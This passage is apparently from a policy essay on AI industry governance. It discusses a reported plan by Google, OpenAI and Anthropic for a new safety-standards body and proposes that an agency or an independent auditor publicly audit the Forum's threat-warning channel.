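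The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026, citing unnamed people, that the three companies hoped to launch another body of their own by early 2027, for AI safety standards and without government oversight. Nothing in the reported plan suggests that the new body would pass on threat information, and there is little reason for it to do so, because its founders can already do that through the Forum.

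The channel could have public oversight without being run by a public agency. Each year, an agency or an independent auditor could check how many warnings the Forum's members sent, how long those warnings took to arrive and which applicants the Forum turned away. The security teams could keep the domains and the details of each attack to themselves, and excluded developers could complain to the agency or auditor.
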